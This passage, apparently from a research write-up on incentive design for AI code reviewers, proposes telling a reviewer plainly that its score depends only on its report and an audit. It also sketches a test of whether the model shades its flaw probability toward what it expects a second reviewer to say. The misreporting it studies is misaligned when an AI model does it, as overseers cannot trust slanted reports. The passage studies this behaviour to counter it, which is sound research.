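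The experiments also changed what models read, not how developers trained them. A reviewer that has learned to report flaws through training on audited patches may not need to recognise that honesty is dominant. The evidence is more relevant to a model that acts on a description of its reward, as the reward-seeking models in the first section did. The auction results suggest telling such a reviewer plainly that its score depends only on its own report and the audit, leaving out any request to predict reviewer 2, and testing the exact wording on the model that will read it.

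A direct test would need cases where the honest report is known. The operator could tell reviewer 1 that half of all patches are flawed and that the 90%-accurate check from an earlier section has flagged this one, so the correct probability of a flaw is 90%. The operator would also tell some copies of the reviewer that reviewer 2 dismisses most objections. Under the audit reward, this information should not change the reported probability, so any change would measure how far the model still bases its report on what it expects from reviewer 2.
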